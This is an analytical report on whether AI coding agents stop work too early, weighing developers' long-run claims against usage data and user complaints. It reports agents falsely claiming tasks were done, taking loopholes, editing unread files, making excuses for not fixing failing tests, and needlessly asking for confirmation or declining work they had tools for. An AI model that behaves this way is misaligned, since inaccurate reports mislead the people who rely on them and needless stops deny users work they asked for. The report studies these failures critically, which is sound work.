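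OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), dated a day before the announcement, is longer and more careful, and it doesn't include the 24-hour claim. It mentions 24 hours only as the usual time limit for MLE-bench, a benchmark in which agents train machine-learning models for data-science competitions, though some experiments there allow up to 100 hours. If the long runs came from work like this, the agent may have spent much of the time waiting for training to finish, but this is a guess because OpenAI doesn't connect the long runs to MLE-bench.

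The system card is more informative about whether compaction helps. OpenAI gave the model up to 10 context windows in its cybersecurity evaluations and credits compaction for much of the improvement over earlier models. Outside testers found less:

- METR had access to compaction but, in the time it had, didn't find that the model did significantly better than in METR's usual harness.
- Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, switched compaction on for tasks where an earlier run had used over 100,000 tokens. Performance improved slightly overall, but some settings got worse.
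- Irregular, a security company, had little time to try compaction. The model solved 26 of its 41 hacking challenges, and GPT-5 had solved 29.

These results don't contradict OpenAI's, because the testers had limited time and OpenAI trained the model for its own form of compaction. But OpenAI remains the only source for the large benefit, and nobody outside the company tested the 24-hour claim. Apollo also found that the model falsely claimed to have completed certain tasks more often than GPT-5 did, which is a reason to check any "successful result" independently.

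### Why the longest run is a poor guide to the typical run

The longest run in a set depends on how many runs the set contains. Suppose that an agent's runs average one hour and that its chance of stopping is the same at every moment. Half its runs last less than about 42 minutes. If *m* is the average length and *N* is the number of runs, the longest is expected to last about

*m* × (ln *N* + 0.58)

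| Number of runs | Expected longest run, if the average is 1 hour |
|---|---|
| 100 | 5.2 hours |
| 10,000 | 9.8 hours |
| 1,000,000 | 14.4 hours |

Every row describes the same agent, so a developer could nearly triple its record by testing more. A better model could also have a shorter record. An agent whose runs average an hour and a half would have an expected longest run of 7.8 hours over 100 runs, compared with 9.8 hours over 10,000 runs for the weaker agent in the table.

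The formula gives an expected longest run of 30 hours for 100 runs that average 5.8 hours, and also for a million runs that average 2.1 hours. Without the number of runs, a reader can't estimate the average run length from a claim like "more than 30 hours".

Real run lengths vary mostly because tasks differ in length. An agent that works properly will run for 30 hours only if someone gives it a task that takes that long, and ordinary use contains few such tasks. In Anthropic's data for Claude Code, even the 99.9th-percentile turn lasted about 45 minutes.

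The longest reported run can get longer while ordinary runs get shorter. Among OpenAI's employees, the lightest tenth of turns used 93.7% fewer tokens with GPT-5-Codex than with GPT-5, while in the heaviest tenth GPT-5-Codex spent about twice as long reasoning, editing and testing. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max used 30% fewer thinking tokens than its predecessor when both were set to medium effort. An announcement that gave only the 24-hour figure would leave out these reductions.

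Developers still have a reasonable case for reporting the longest run. Edwards notes that earlier agents typically lost coherence over long periods, so one successful 30-hour run shows that such runs are possible. If an agent's runs averaged one hour, with a constant chance of stopping, the chance that any particular run would last 30 hours would be about one in ten trillion, too small for any plausible amount of testing to produce one. A 30-hour run therefore shows that, on at least one kind of task, the agent's chance of stopping is far lower than a one-hour average implies.

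A claimed run length is useful to a company deciding whether to build a product around overnight jobs. A median run length wouldn't help it much, since most requests and turns are short. The claim would be more useful if developers also reported the number of attempts on tasks of that length and the share that lasted to the end. They could probably supply both, since they ran the tests.

### Eleven days to port Bun

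A project can last much longer than any run within it. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes porting Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun had about 535,000 lines of Zig code, and the port took 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude.

The eleven-day port could have been one unbroken run of 264 hours, or 264 one-hour runs with a message from the engineer between them. The headline would be the same, but in the second case the agent would have handed control back hundreds of times. With an engineer there to restart it, each stop might have added only a few minutes. The port is strong evidence of how much work one person can get through with an agent, but its length is very weak evidence of how often the agent stopped.

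An Anthropic engineer asked Fable 5.2 to build a prototype operating system from an empty folder. Over eight days, the model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents that wrote, tested and reviewed the code around the clock. Most of the individual runs could still have been short. If each of 1,000 subagents had run once for an hour, an average of about five would have been working at any time during those 192 hours.

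When a subagent stops, control goes back to the main agent, which can check the work and start another. A subagent that quits early then uses extra tokens and time but doesn't interrupt a person. This is an improvement for the user, but it comes from how the agents are organized and would happen even if each subagent were as likely to quit as before. Measuring handback requires knowing how long the main agent went without a message from the engineer, and Mediasat doesn't report that.

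In the other Fable 5.2 project, a team of 1,000 agents rewrote the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The team took 30 hours, compared with 11 days for an earlier research version of Claude. Anthropic had presented 30 hours as an impressively long run for Sonnet 4.5, but here presented it as impressively fast. This is also the best-checked result in the table, since a proof with a missing step doesn't pass the checker.

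OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra also show a higher score with shorter runs. On OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer use, Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes, in a simulation of the delays involved. OpenAI updated the Codex harness at the same time and credits the speedup to the model and harness together. It also trained Astra to complete tasks with fewer retries. An agent might retry less because its first attempt works or because it gives up sooner, and Astra's higher score suggests that the first reason is the main one here.

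### "Without hand-holding"

Some release claims describe persistence without giving a run length. Anthropic says its staff found that Opus 4.5 handled ambiguity "without hand-holding", but it gives no count of questions or interruptions for that model or any earlier one.

The same announcement includes 21 statements from customers with early access. Only one customer gives the length of a run, praising the model's consistent performance through 30-minute autonomous coding sessions. That is far shorter than the more than 30 hours Anthropic had claimed for Sonnet 4.5 two months earlier. At least six customers praise the model for using fewer tokens, steps or attempts, but none of the 21 says how often the model stopped too soon.

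Anthropic chose these customer statements, so they can't show how common the experience was. Customers also sometimes repeat the release claim itself. Crouse (2025), in *Anthropic’s Claude Sonnet 4.5 Can Code Autonomously for 30+ Hours*, quotes the chief executive of iGent AI, who said in Anthropic's announcement that the model handles "30+ hours of autonomous coding". This could be a separate observation or the one behind Anthropic's own claim. The commentator thezvi writes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that the statements published with Fable 5.2 are "still AI-written", though more substantial than they used to be. If so, their exact wording is weak evidence of what the customers saw.

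The most useful testimony comes from Silas Alberti, head of research at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. He has tested nearly every Claude model inside Devin, and according to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026), Fable 5 is the first he would trust to run overnight. This is one person's judgement about many successive models in one product, which is closer to a fair comparison than a single record run. But Devin itself has changed over the same period, and trusting an agent overnight also means trusting it not to break anything. Sonnet 4.5's claimed thirty-hour run would have included at least one night, so if Alberti tested that model, a record run of that length was not enough for him to trust it overnight.

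Anthropic did quantify one related claim, that Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 were 65% less likely than Sonnet 3.7 to use shortcuts or loopholes on agent tasks especially prone to them. The comparison is appropriate for Sonnet 4, because it and Sonnet 3.7 are successive models of the same size. But the absolute reduction depends on how often Sonnet 3.7 took shortcuts. If it did so in 40% of those tasks, the rate would fall to 14%, and if it did so in 4%, the rate would fall to 1.4%. The reduction is relevant because an agent that takes a shortcut and reports success has made a false completion report, but the figure doesn't cover agents that simply stop and ask.

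For its main Sonnet 4.5 score on SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic added a line to the prompt telling the model to use tools as much as possible, "ideally more than 100 times", so some of the persistence in that test came from the prompt. Users can get a similar effect by setting a goal in Claude Code. Thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes advice to give the model success criteria to check its results against. An agent that finds a criterion unmet has a reason to continue.

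Anthropic acknowledges in *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* that on long tasks its newest model "sometimes ends a turn before the work is done". The agent may hand back early by listing what remains, offering to continue, or stopping at an ordinary obstacle such as a timeout. Anthropic suggests adding an instruction not to stop while requested work remains.

It gives no rate for these stops. Its list of problems follows a statement that Fable 5.2 behaves differently from earlier models in a few ways, which could mean that early stopping has become more common since Fable 5.1. But the list also includes general advice, so this isn't clear.

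Early stops are more common at low or medium effort, and Anthropic recommends high effort, the default for developers, for long unattended runs. Two people using the same model at different effort levels could therefore see quite different handback rates. Comparing Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2 at the same level doesn't fully remove the effect of effort, because Anthropic warns that the amount of thinking at each level can differ between models.

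## Usage data from deployed agents

Usage data cover everyone's runs, including the many short jobs that release announcements leave out in favor of the developer's best runs. The weakness of these data is that users choose the tasks, and they choose different ones once a new model arrives.

Four publications matter most here. Anthropic published a usage study of Claude Code in February 2026 and *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* in June 2026. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* is an outside analysis of Claude Code's activity logs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, covers the agents that OpenAI's own researchers use.

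| Publication | What it counted | Who chose the tasks | Publisher's interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | Elapsed time per turn, interruptions, reasons for stopping | Claude Code's users, and Anthropic's staff for the internal figures | Sells Claude Code, and argues against rules that would make people approve every action |
| Anthropic, June | Actions per prompt, who made the decisions, success | About 235,000 Claude Code users | Sells Claude Code, and gains if people outside software take it up |
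| Jellyfish Research | Elapsed time per turn by model, code changes per turn | Engineers at companies whose logs Jellyfish receives | Sells software that tracks engineering teams' output |
| OpenAI, November | Share of delegated tasks that agents completed unaided | OpenAI's researchers | Sells Codex, has a public target for automating AI research, and wants the law to require such reports |

None of the four figures counts early handbacks, and no developer publishes such counts by model version. Each figure therefore needs some analysis before it can be used to assess the developers' claim.

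### 45 seconds and 45 minutes

Anthropic timed the turns in all interactive Claude Code sessions. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was about as steady. The 99.9th percentile, however, rose from under 25 minutes around the start of October 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then declined somewhat from mid-January.

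The flat median doesn't count against the developers' claim, because a 45-second job gives an agent few chances to stop too soon. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions that open-source developers had agreed to publish. The most common specific request, at 18.2% of prompts, was to explain existing code. An agent that does this in 45 seconds has finished the job, and a better model would, if anything, finish sooner.

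Anthropic attributes the rise at the extreme only partly to better models. If capability alone drove it, the curve should have jumped at each model launch, but it climbed steadily through a period that included the releases of Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Anthropic suggests that experienced users also came to trust the agent and gave it more ambitious work, while the product kept improving. It concludes that models can already handle more autonomy than people give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang".

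Some of its other data support the part about trust. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Anthropic acknowledges that some of the more experienced users may just have eventually changed a default setting they never liked.

However, users don't all switch models on launch day, and those who do may need weeks to discover which long jobs the new one can manage. Jellyfish Research suggests that this happened with Opus 4.7. A gain that came entirely from the model could therefore appear as a gradual rise. The January decline is better evidence than the smooth rise that something besides the model affects this figure, since no model got worse that month.

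Latent Space, an AI newsletter, read the same chart as showing a rebound after Anthropic released Opus 4.6, which would be the kind of jump that Anthropic says is missing. But Opus 4.6 came out in February and Anthropic published on February 18, so the rebound covers less than three weeks.

### What a doubled user base does to a percentile

Anthropic suggests two possible reasons for the decline. People returning from the holidays may have moved from hobby projects to narrower tasks at work. Claude Code's user base also doubled between January and mid-February, which could produce a decline by itself.

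Suppose established users make a million turns in a week, and 1,000 of those turns last longer than 45 minutes. The 99.9th percentile is then 45 minutes. Newcomers add another million turns, but they are cautious, and only 200 of their turns last that long. Now 1,200 of the two million turns, or 0.06%, exceed 45 minutes. The 99.9th percentile is the length that 2,000 turns exceed, so it must be shorter than 45 minutes.

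The size of the drop depends on how quickly turns become rarer as they get longer. In Jellyfish's logs, one turn in 100 lasts longer than 27 minutes, and one in 1,000 lasts longer than 94 minutes. If Anthropic's turns become rarer at the same rate, the percentile would fall to about 34 minutes even though established users work as before. The median would not reflect this drop as long as the newcomers' ordinary turns also last about 45 seconds.

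Newcomers probably held the percentile down in the autumn too, since Claude Code was also growing quickly then. If so, established users' longest turns grew by more than the chart shows. The rise from 25 to 45 minutes is a net change that also reflects newcomers, harder tasks, faster models and a changing product.

A commenter on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, asked whether the extreme tail measures capability "or just how extreme users use Claude". Following a fixed group of users, such as everyone who signed up in September and was still active in January, would exclude newcomers but not the effect of users' growing trust. Accounting for that would require a separate comparison of equally experienced users on different models.

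The users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, changed even more. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a paper by OpenAI staff and paid academic contractors, found that the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, fastest among people who aren't software developers. Over the same months, the share of individual users who submitted at least one task that would take a human more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. More newcomers should shorten the longest turns and more ambitious tasks should lengthen them, so Codex's turn lengths could have risen or fallen even with the model unchanged.

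### Fewer interventions among Anthropic's staff

Anthropic also studied its own employees' use of Claude Code. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, a drop of 39%. Claude sorted the sessions into four levels of complexity and judged which ones succeeded. Over the same period, the success rate at the most complex level doubled. Without a starting rate, this could mean a rise from 10% to 20% or from 40% to 80%.

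This is better evidence than the turn lengths, since a company's staff changes less than a public user base. But a person makes an intervention and an agent makes a handback, so counting one doesn't count the other. Take a session in which the agent pauses four times for no good reason, the user types "continue" each time, and the user also corrects one mistake. That makes five interventions. Two different successors could both bring it down to four:

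| Agent | Needless pauses | Corrections | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Successor that makes no mistakes | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Successor that rarely pauses | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Needless pauses did not change in one successor and fell by three-quarters in the other. The staff may also have learned to write fuller instructions, which would prevent both pauses and corrections.

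The doubled success rate makes it less likely that interventions fell merely because employees had stopped checking. It doesn't help separate persistence from skill, because either would raise success and reduce interventions. The success rate covers the hardest tasks, while the intervention figure is an average across sessions, so the two figures don't show that hard tasks needed less help.

### Why Claude Code stops

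Anthropic sampled 500,000 completed turns and used Claude to determine why the agent had stopped in each one. The five most common reasons account for 92% of the total. The last column shows whether each reason meets the definition of early handback.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | When the stop would be early |
|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | One approach was the obvious default and easy to undo |
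| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent could have run the test itself |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | The answer was in the files or the earlier conversation |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | Other work remained that didn't depend on them |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | The user had already approved that kind of action |

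The first row matters most because it is the largest. If half of the choices in that row had an obvious answer, those alone would make up about 17% of the stops in the table.

None of the five reasons is "the work was finished", although many turns must end that way. The percentages therefore seem to cover only stops in which Claude asked the user for something. If so, the table excludes turns in which the agent falsely reported completion or gave up.

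Claude was also labeling the behavior of Claude models. Anthropic's staff merged and renamed a few of the categories, but privacy rules kept them from reading the underlying sessions. A model that thought a question was necessary when it asked may well think so again when it classifies the question, so a version of this study that sorted stops into needed and needless would be better with a different judge.

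Users interrupted Claude most often to supply missing context or corrections (32%), and next most often because it was slow, hanging or doing too much (17%). Stopping too soon isn't among the listed reasons because users can't interrupt an agent that has already stopped, so interruption data can't show how often agents quit early.

Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model has some sense of its own uncertainty. It adds that Claude may ask at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude proposes a plan before making changes, may affect how often it asks.

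Complex tasks also involve more steps, and so more opportunities to ask. If the simplest tasks take 5 steps and the most complex take 50, an agent that asks twice as many questions on the most complex tasks asks a fifth as many per step. Anthropic's data on agents that other companies build with its models fit this reading. People were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones, though Claude made these judgments too and sometimes wrongly judged that a person was involved.

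### Sessions that outsiders can read

Nobody outside Anthropic can check the company's labels against the transcripts. The SWE-chat sessions are public, and the Stanford researchers who collected them don't sell a coding agent. However, about 69% of the SWE-chat data comes from Claude Code, and the developers chose their own tasks. They also aren't typical users, because they are enthusiasts who installed a logging tool and work on public code.

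In Baumann and colleagues' data, the 99.9th-percentile turn lasts almost an hour, a little longer than in Anthropic's. The two studies seem to disagree about how often agents ask questions. Anthropic found that Claude Code asks for clarification more often than people interrupt it, while Baumann and colleagues found that agents rarely stop to ask. The studies cover different populations and perhaps use different definitions. Anthropic's largest category is offering a choice, which a stricter reader might not count as a request for clarification.

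Users in SWE-chat interrupted 4.5% of turns. In another 45.7%, they pushed back after the agent stopped, by correcting it, rejecting the work or reporting a failure. Some of this pushback followed an early handback, as when the agent says "all done" and the user replies with an error message. In other cases, users changed their minds about finished work.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) classified objections of this kind in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*. Their 20,574 sessions came from an earlier release of SWE-chat and from developers who had exported them with another tool. They used GPT-5.4 to extract 16,118 episodes in which a developer pushed back. The agent had misreported the state of its own work in 22.58% of these episodes, or about 3,600, which is roughly one for every six sessions. The count excludes false reports that developers believed.

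Some of their other examples are clear early handbacks. Agents kept asking for confirmation even after users had repeatedly told them not to. Another agent declined to take a screenshot although it had a browser tool that could take one.

Between September 2024 and April 2026, the overall rate of these episodes fell, while inaccurate self-reports grew as a share of them. Agents may well have misreported their work less often over that period, with other faults declining faster. Early stops can likewise become less frequent while growing as a share of failed runs.

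That would mildly support the developers, but Tang and colleagues couldn't tie the trend to models. Most of their sessions don't include which model was running, and in the rest, Claude models wrote 94.9% of the labeled responses. That is too lopsided to compare Claude with GPT, but comparing successive Claude models might still be possible, and the public SWE-chat transcripts look like the best place for an outsider to try.

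In their data, the median Codex session has one user message and the median Claude Code session has five. This difference is hard to interpret, because Codex may finish in one turn, its users may give up after one turn, or they may use it for smaller jobs. The Codex sample is also much smaller, with 517 sessions against 6,648 for Claude Code.

### How much depends on the person typing

Anthropic's June study covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A typical session has about four turns. Each prompt sets off around 10 actions on average, such as reading a file or running a command, and sometimes over 100.

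The number of actions depends heavily on the user. Claude rated how well each person seemed to understand the task, on a five-point scale from novice to expert. A novice's prompt typically led to about 5 actions and an expert's to about 12. The number also varied with how much the user delegated. Claude took about 8 actions per turn when the user made over 80% of the decisions about how to do the work, and about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the decisions about what to do.

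Some of the gap between novices and experts comes from the work they bring. After adjusting for the kind of work, its value, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, Anthropic found that each step up the scale added 9% more actions. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 41% more, compared with 140% before the adjustment. Differences between users can therefore produce an increase in work per prompt that would look like a good upgrade to the agent. Precise instructions probably leave the agent with less reason to stop and check.

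The work itself also changed over the seven months:

| Kind of session | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing broken code | 33% | 19% |
| Deploying, configuring and running software | 14% | 21% |
| Writing documents and analyzing data | About 10% | About 20% |

The estimated value of an average session, based on what freelancers charge for similar jobs, rose by 27%. Success rates also rose among sessions that produced code. Better agents would produce both increases, and this is the study's most favorable finding for developers. But users may also have become better at choosing what to delegate, and a classifier judged success from the transcript, without data on whether anyone used the code.

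The measure closest to quitting is the share of troubled sessions that Anthropic calls abandoned, meaning that they failed and produced no code. That share was 19% for novices and 5–7% for everyone else, which Anthropic takes to mean that novices give up more easily. But a session would look the same if the agent stopped, reported that it was stuck and got no reply, and novices are the users least likely to know what to tell it next.

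The study excludes non-interactive use, in which a program starts the agent and no user is present. Anthropic describes this as a substantial share of activity. Early handback does the most damage there because no one can type "continue". The study's adjustment for model family shows that Anthropic can link sessions to the models that ran them, so it could probably break down stops by model version.

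### Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 in Jellyfish's logs

Jellyfish does break its data down by version, comparing two successive models of the same size. Its logs come from engineers at companies. The median turn in them lasts one minute, the 99th percentile 27 minutes and the 99.9th 94 minutes. Jellyfish's formula for turn length adds a minute to every turn, so no turn can measure less than one minute, and the median is consistent with Anthropic's 45 seconds.

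Under Opus 4.6, the 99.9th percentile of turn length stayed between about 70 and 100 minutes. Under Opus 4.7, it started lower, spiked above 150 minutes during early adoption, and settled near 90 by late April 2026. Ninety minutes is within Opus 4.6's range, so after the spike the two models' longest turns were about equally long, although Jellyfish Research concludes that the new model "pushed the boundaries" of how long agents can run.

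Few people use a model in its first days, and those who do tend to try their biggest jobs on it, which could explain the spike. If 5,000 turns a day ran on Opus 4.7, the 99.9th percentile would be roughly the fifth-longest turn of the day, and a handful of users could double it. Jellyfish doesn't report the number of turns per day. Its Opus 4.7 line also begins in mid-March, before the model's April release, which suggests that the earliest points come from very few users.

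Turn length in these logs includes idle time, so a long turn is not necessarily a sign of persistence. In a small sample of the longest runs, one agent took over three hours because it was waiting for a project's automated checks to finish, which may have been the right thing to do. Another woke every ten minutes to look at something and produced no output.

The definition of a turn may cause a worse problem. According to Jellyfish's appendix, a turn ends just before the user's next input, and its length includes gaps in Claude Code's activity. Taken literally, if an agent quit after five minutes and its user replied an hour later, the early handback would count as an hour-long run. The appendix also describes a turn as a stretch of consecutive active minutes, which would avoid this error, and it isn't clear which definition Jellyfish used.

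Jellyfish also describes long-running agents as more productive. Turns in the longest 0.1% averaged 0.404 commits (saved sets of code changes), about 20 times the 0.020 average for turns below the 90th percentile. But these long turns lasted at least 94 minutes, while the median turn lasted one minute, so they probably produced fewer commits per minute. Jellyfish acknowledges that it can't tell a user who interrupts an agent from one who adds information, and it doesn't record why agents stop.

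### Research tasks that OpenAI's agents finish unaided

OpenAI's November figures come closest to measuring whether agents finish a job. They cover tasks that the company's researchers gave to agents in the course of their work.

| Human time the task would take | Completed unaided, March 2026 | Completed unaided, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Of the two-to-four-hour tasks, 77% in March and 54% in October either failed or needed a person. These figures are upper limits on the share of tasks with an early handback, because a false completion report counts as a failure and a needless pause requires someone to reply. Early handbacks could still have become more common, for example by rising from 20% of tasks to 30% while wrong answers and other failures fell from 57% to 24%.

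Some of the remainder also reflects good behavior. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes an example from Anthropic in which Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. A strict count of unaided work would record that task as needing help, although the agent was right to stop and ask.

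The researchers chose what to delegate, and their choices changed. The Rundown AI notes that better models and better choices could both explain the improvement. Success rates vary by the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. If researchers delegated only monitoring and serving code, and monitoring grew from 10% of tasks to 40%, overall success would rise from 30% to 47% even if the success rate for each kind of work stayed the same.

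Some evidence suggests that the mix moved this way. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report with the same main title, lists monitoring among the uses that had grown most notably since January. Coding also grew, so the shift may have been much smaller than in the example. Comparing March with October separately for each kind of work would remove most of the effect, though researchers would still have learned which monitoring jobs an agent can handle.

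In the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention. An automated classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If an agent stopped halfway and the researcher quietly finished the job, the outcome may well have been uncertain, so the data may be missing some early handbacks. According to Naam, OpenAI updated its method between the two reports, so the September and November figures don't form one series.

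TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that one continuing problem is work that looks complete but contains mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct. This is another case of false completion reports, here among some of the most experienced users of agents.

OpenAI's agents also ran for longer in total. In October, each researcher's agents worked an average of 5.7 eight-hour days per calendar day, or about 46 hours. Much of this came from running several agents at once, and over two-thirds of researchers averaged daily peaks of four or more. As with the eleven-day port of Bun, total hours don't show how often any one agent stopped.

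Naam used OpenAI's figures to estimate the length of the longest tasks that agents can complete 80% of the time. He got about 16 minutes of human work, after adjusting in the agents' favor for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for tool failures. Google has published similar data for a single period, which gives about nine minutes.

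## Reports from testers and users

User complaints and developers' pre-release feedback from testers record whether people thought an agent had quit too soon, which turn lengths and interruption counts don't. But in both cases people choose when to speak up, and satisfied users mostly keep quiet.

The most detailed complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, senior director of AI at the chip maker AMD. She filed a report about Claude Code on GitHub in early April 2026, according to PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'*. The report covers 6,852 sessions, 234,760 tool calls and over 18,000 prompts from four software projects, between late January and early April. Its best-known figure comes from a script that looks for signs of an agent quitting. According to openclaweco's *Claude Code's Performance Degrades Significantly*, the script never fired before March 8 and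 then fired 173 times in 17 days. TechRadar describes this as an increase from zero to around ten a day.

### What the detector counted

Claude Code lets users attach scripts, called hooks, to certain events in a session, including the end of a turn, which Anthropic's documentation calls Stop. A Stop hook can inspect what happened and, for instance, refuse the stop and send the agent back to work. The AMD team's script, stop-phrase-guard, searched for phrases that agents tend to use when they are about to leave work undone. knowledge-space's *Agent Scope Evasion* breaks the hits down by type. The last column applies the definition of early handback.

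| Type of phrase | Hits | Example | Early handback? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership dodging | 73 | "not caused by my changes" | Only if fixing the fault was part of the job |
| Permission-seeking | 40 | "should I continue?" | Usually |
| Premature stopping | 18 | "good stopping point" | If work remained |
| Known limitation | 14 | "future work" | If the agent could have fixed it |
| Session length | 4 | "continue in a new session" | Usually |

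These add up to 149, so the breakdown is missing 24 of the 173 hits. The three types that most clearly describe an agent stopping (permission-seeking, premature stopping and session length) account for 62. Even if all the missing hits belonged with them, the total would be 86, or about half. So probably four or five of the "ten a day" are early handbacks.

In most of the remaining cases, the agent left a fault alone because it believed someone else had caused it. Whether that is a failing depends on the user. One developer in the Hacker News discussion had added an instruction to fix every failing test, whoever broke it. A developer with a large, messy project might prefer the agent to mention old failures without fixing them.

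Phrase matching also produces both false positives and false negatives. It flags an agent that finishes its work and honestly notes a "known limitation", but misses one that writes "all tests pass" without having run them, which is the more damaging fault.

The team sent about 290 prompts a day on average, so 17 days would include roughly 4,900 turns. On that estimate, the detector fired on about 3.5% of turns, and its 62 clearer hits amount to about 1.3%. The true share of turns could be lower, because the hook can fire more than once in a turn if it refuses a stop and the agent tries to stop again.

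### The zero before March 8

A count of zero is informative only if the script was already running or was later run on the old logs. Neither openclaweco nor knowledge-space gives the date the team installed it. If the team wrote the script because the agent had started to quit, the earlier count would be zero regardless of what the agent had been doing.

Other figures in the report don't have this problem, since they come from the session logs themselves.

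| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Files read for each file edited | 6.6 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files the agent hadn't read first | 6.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 11.4 |
| Prompts with negative sentiment | 5.8% | 9.8% |

In the first row, "before" means January 30 to February 12 and "after" means the weeks from March 8. An agent that edits a file without reading it is cutting corners, which is different from handing back early. But these changes are too large to be due to chance, and the users' mood can't have caused the first two, so either the agent or the work the team gave it changed.

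The interruption figures suggest that the team interrupted the agent unusually rarely during the good weeks. At about 13 tool calls per prompt, 0.9 interruptions per 1,000 calls is roughly 1% of turns, and 11.4 is roughly 15%. Anthropic's figures for its own users were 5% to 9%. Some of the decline may therefore have been a return to normal, although 15% is well above Anthropic's range.

### What else changed that spring

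Boris Cherny, who leads the Claude Code team, answered on GitHub and then, as bcherny, on Hacker News. Anthropic gave a second explanation in late April in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. The first row below comes from Cherny and the others from the April post.

| Date in 2026 | Change | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| February 9 | With Opus 4.6, the model decides how long to think on each turn ("adaptive thinking") | Users can switch it off |
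| March 4 | Default effort falls from high to medium | Reversed on April 7 |
| March 26 | In sessions left idle for over an hour, a bug keeps deleting the agent's earlier reasoning | Fixed on April 10 |
| April 16 | A new instruction asks for final responses of at most 100 words on most tasks | Removed on April 20 |

If the detector's 17 days were consecutive, they ended around March 25, so the last two changes came too late to cause the hits. The cut in effort is a more likely cause. It came four days before the hits began, and Anthropic now warns in its advice on Fable 5.2 that early stops are more common at medium effort than at high.

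But Laurenzo replied that her team was already using the maximum setting, according to *The Claude Code Nerf* (2026). A Hacker News user called noxa, who claims to have written the report, said adaptive thinking was also off. If both statements are true for every session, none of the four changes explains the hits.

Some of the team's sessions may well have run at the medium setting without anyone noticing. Cherny describes the maximum setting as lasting only for the current conversation, and the team ran about 110 sessions a day. Users can make the maximum setting permanent through a settings file, but another commenter complained that it doesn't carry over to subagents.

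Anthropic can check this, because its servers record the effort setting of each request. It did so for another user who had sent in five transcripts, and bcherny confirmed in a later reply that the user's sessions had requested high effort every time. The fault seemed to be adaptive thinking, because the agent had done no reasoning on the turns where it made things up, and its answers were correct on the turns where it had reasoned at length. The April post describes agents that seemed less intelligent, forgetful or repetitive, and doesn't mention adaptive thinking or early stopping.

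Laurenzo blamed a different change, which hides the model's reasoning from the user. Cherny replied that hiding the reasoning doesn't reduce it but keeps it out of the stored transcripts, so an analysis of those transcripts can mistake hidden reasoning for missing reasoning. This is a fair objection to the later figures. It is weaker for February, when the median length of the reasoning fell from about 2,200 characters to 720, because hidden reasoning didn't pass half of the total until about March 8. Of the changes Anthropic has named, only adaptive thinking came early enough to explain the February drop.

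The two sides also disagree about whether users were told of the changes. *The Claude Code Nerf* says that none of them appeared in the release notes. Fortune (2026) reported in mid-April that, according to an Anthropic spokesperson, the change in effort was in the changelog. Cherny says that a dialog box also told users about it.

### What one team's logs can show

Unlike most of the evidence on early handback, the AMD data cover the same people doing the same kind of work with the same product for two months. They can show that something changed for this team and roughly when, but they are much weaker evidence of the cause, because so many other things changed in those weeks. Clubic's *AMD tire à vue sur Anthropic* reports that Claude's daily users rose from 4 million in January to 11.3 million in early March, and that the service had major outages on seven days between March 25 and April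 6.

The logs don't show that Opus 4.6 quits more often than its predecessor. Opus 4.6 came out in February, so at least the January sessions ran on an older Opus. If the detector was running all along, the team used Opus 4.6 for about a month without a single hit, then had ten a day from the same model. If it wasn't, the hits provide no evidence about the older model.

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, concluded from Anthropic's April post that the complaints were "grounded in real problems" and that the models "were not to blame" (Willison, 2026). That is reasonable for the three faults in the post, which were all in the harness or its settings. But one Hacker News user had worked since December in pi, a separate harness that had hardly changed, and still found Claude models unusable over the previous month. Another had noticed the same decline through GitHub Copilot.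 Anthropic says the faults affected only its own products, so its explanation doesn't account for either report.

One commenter said that, in their experience, Claude gave excuses for not fixing failing tests more often under Opus 4.6 than under Opus 4.5, and that Codex didn't do it at all. Another replied that the problem had been around for a long time. Neither gave a count.

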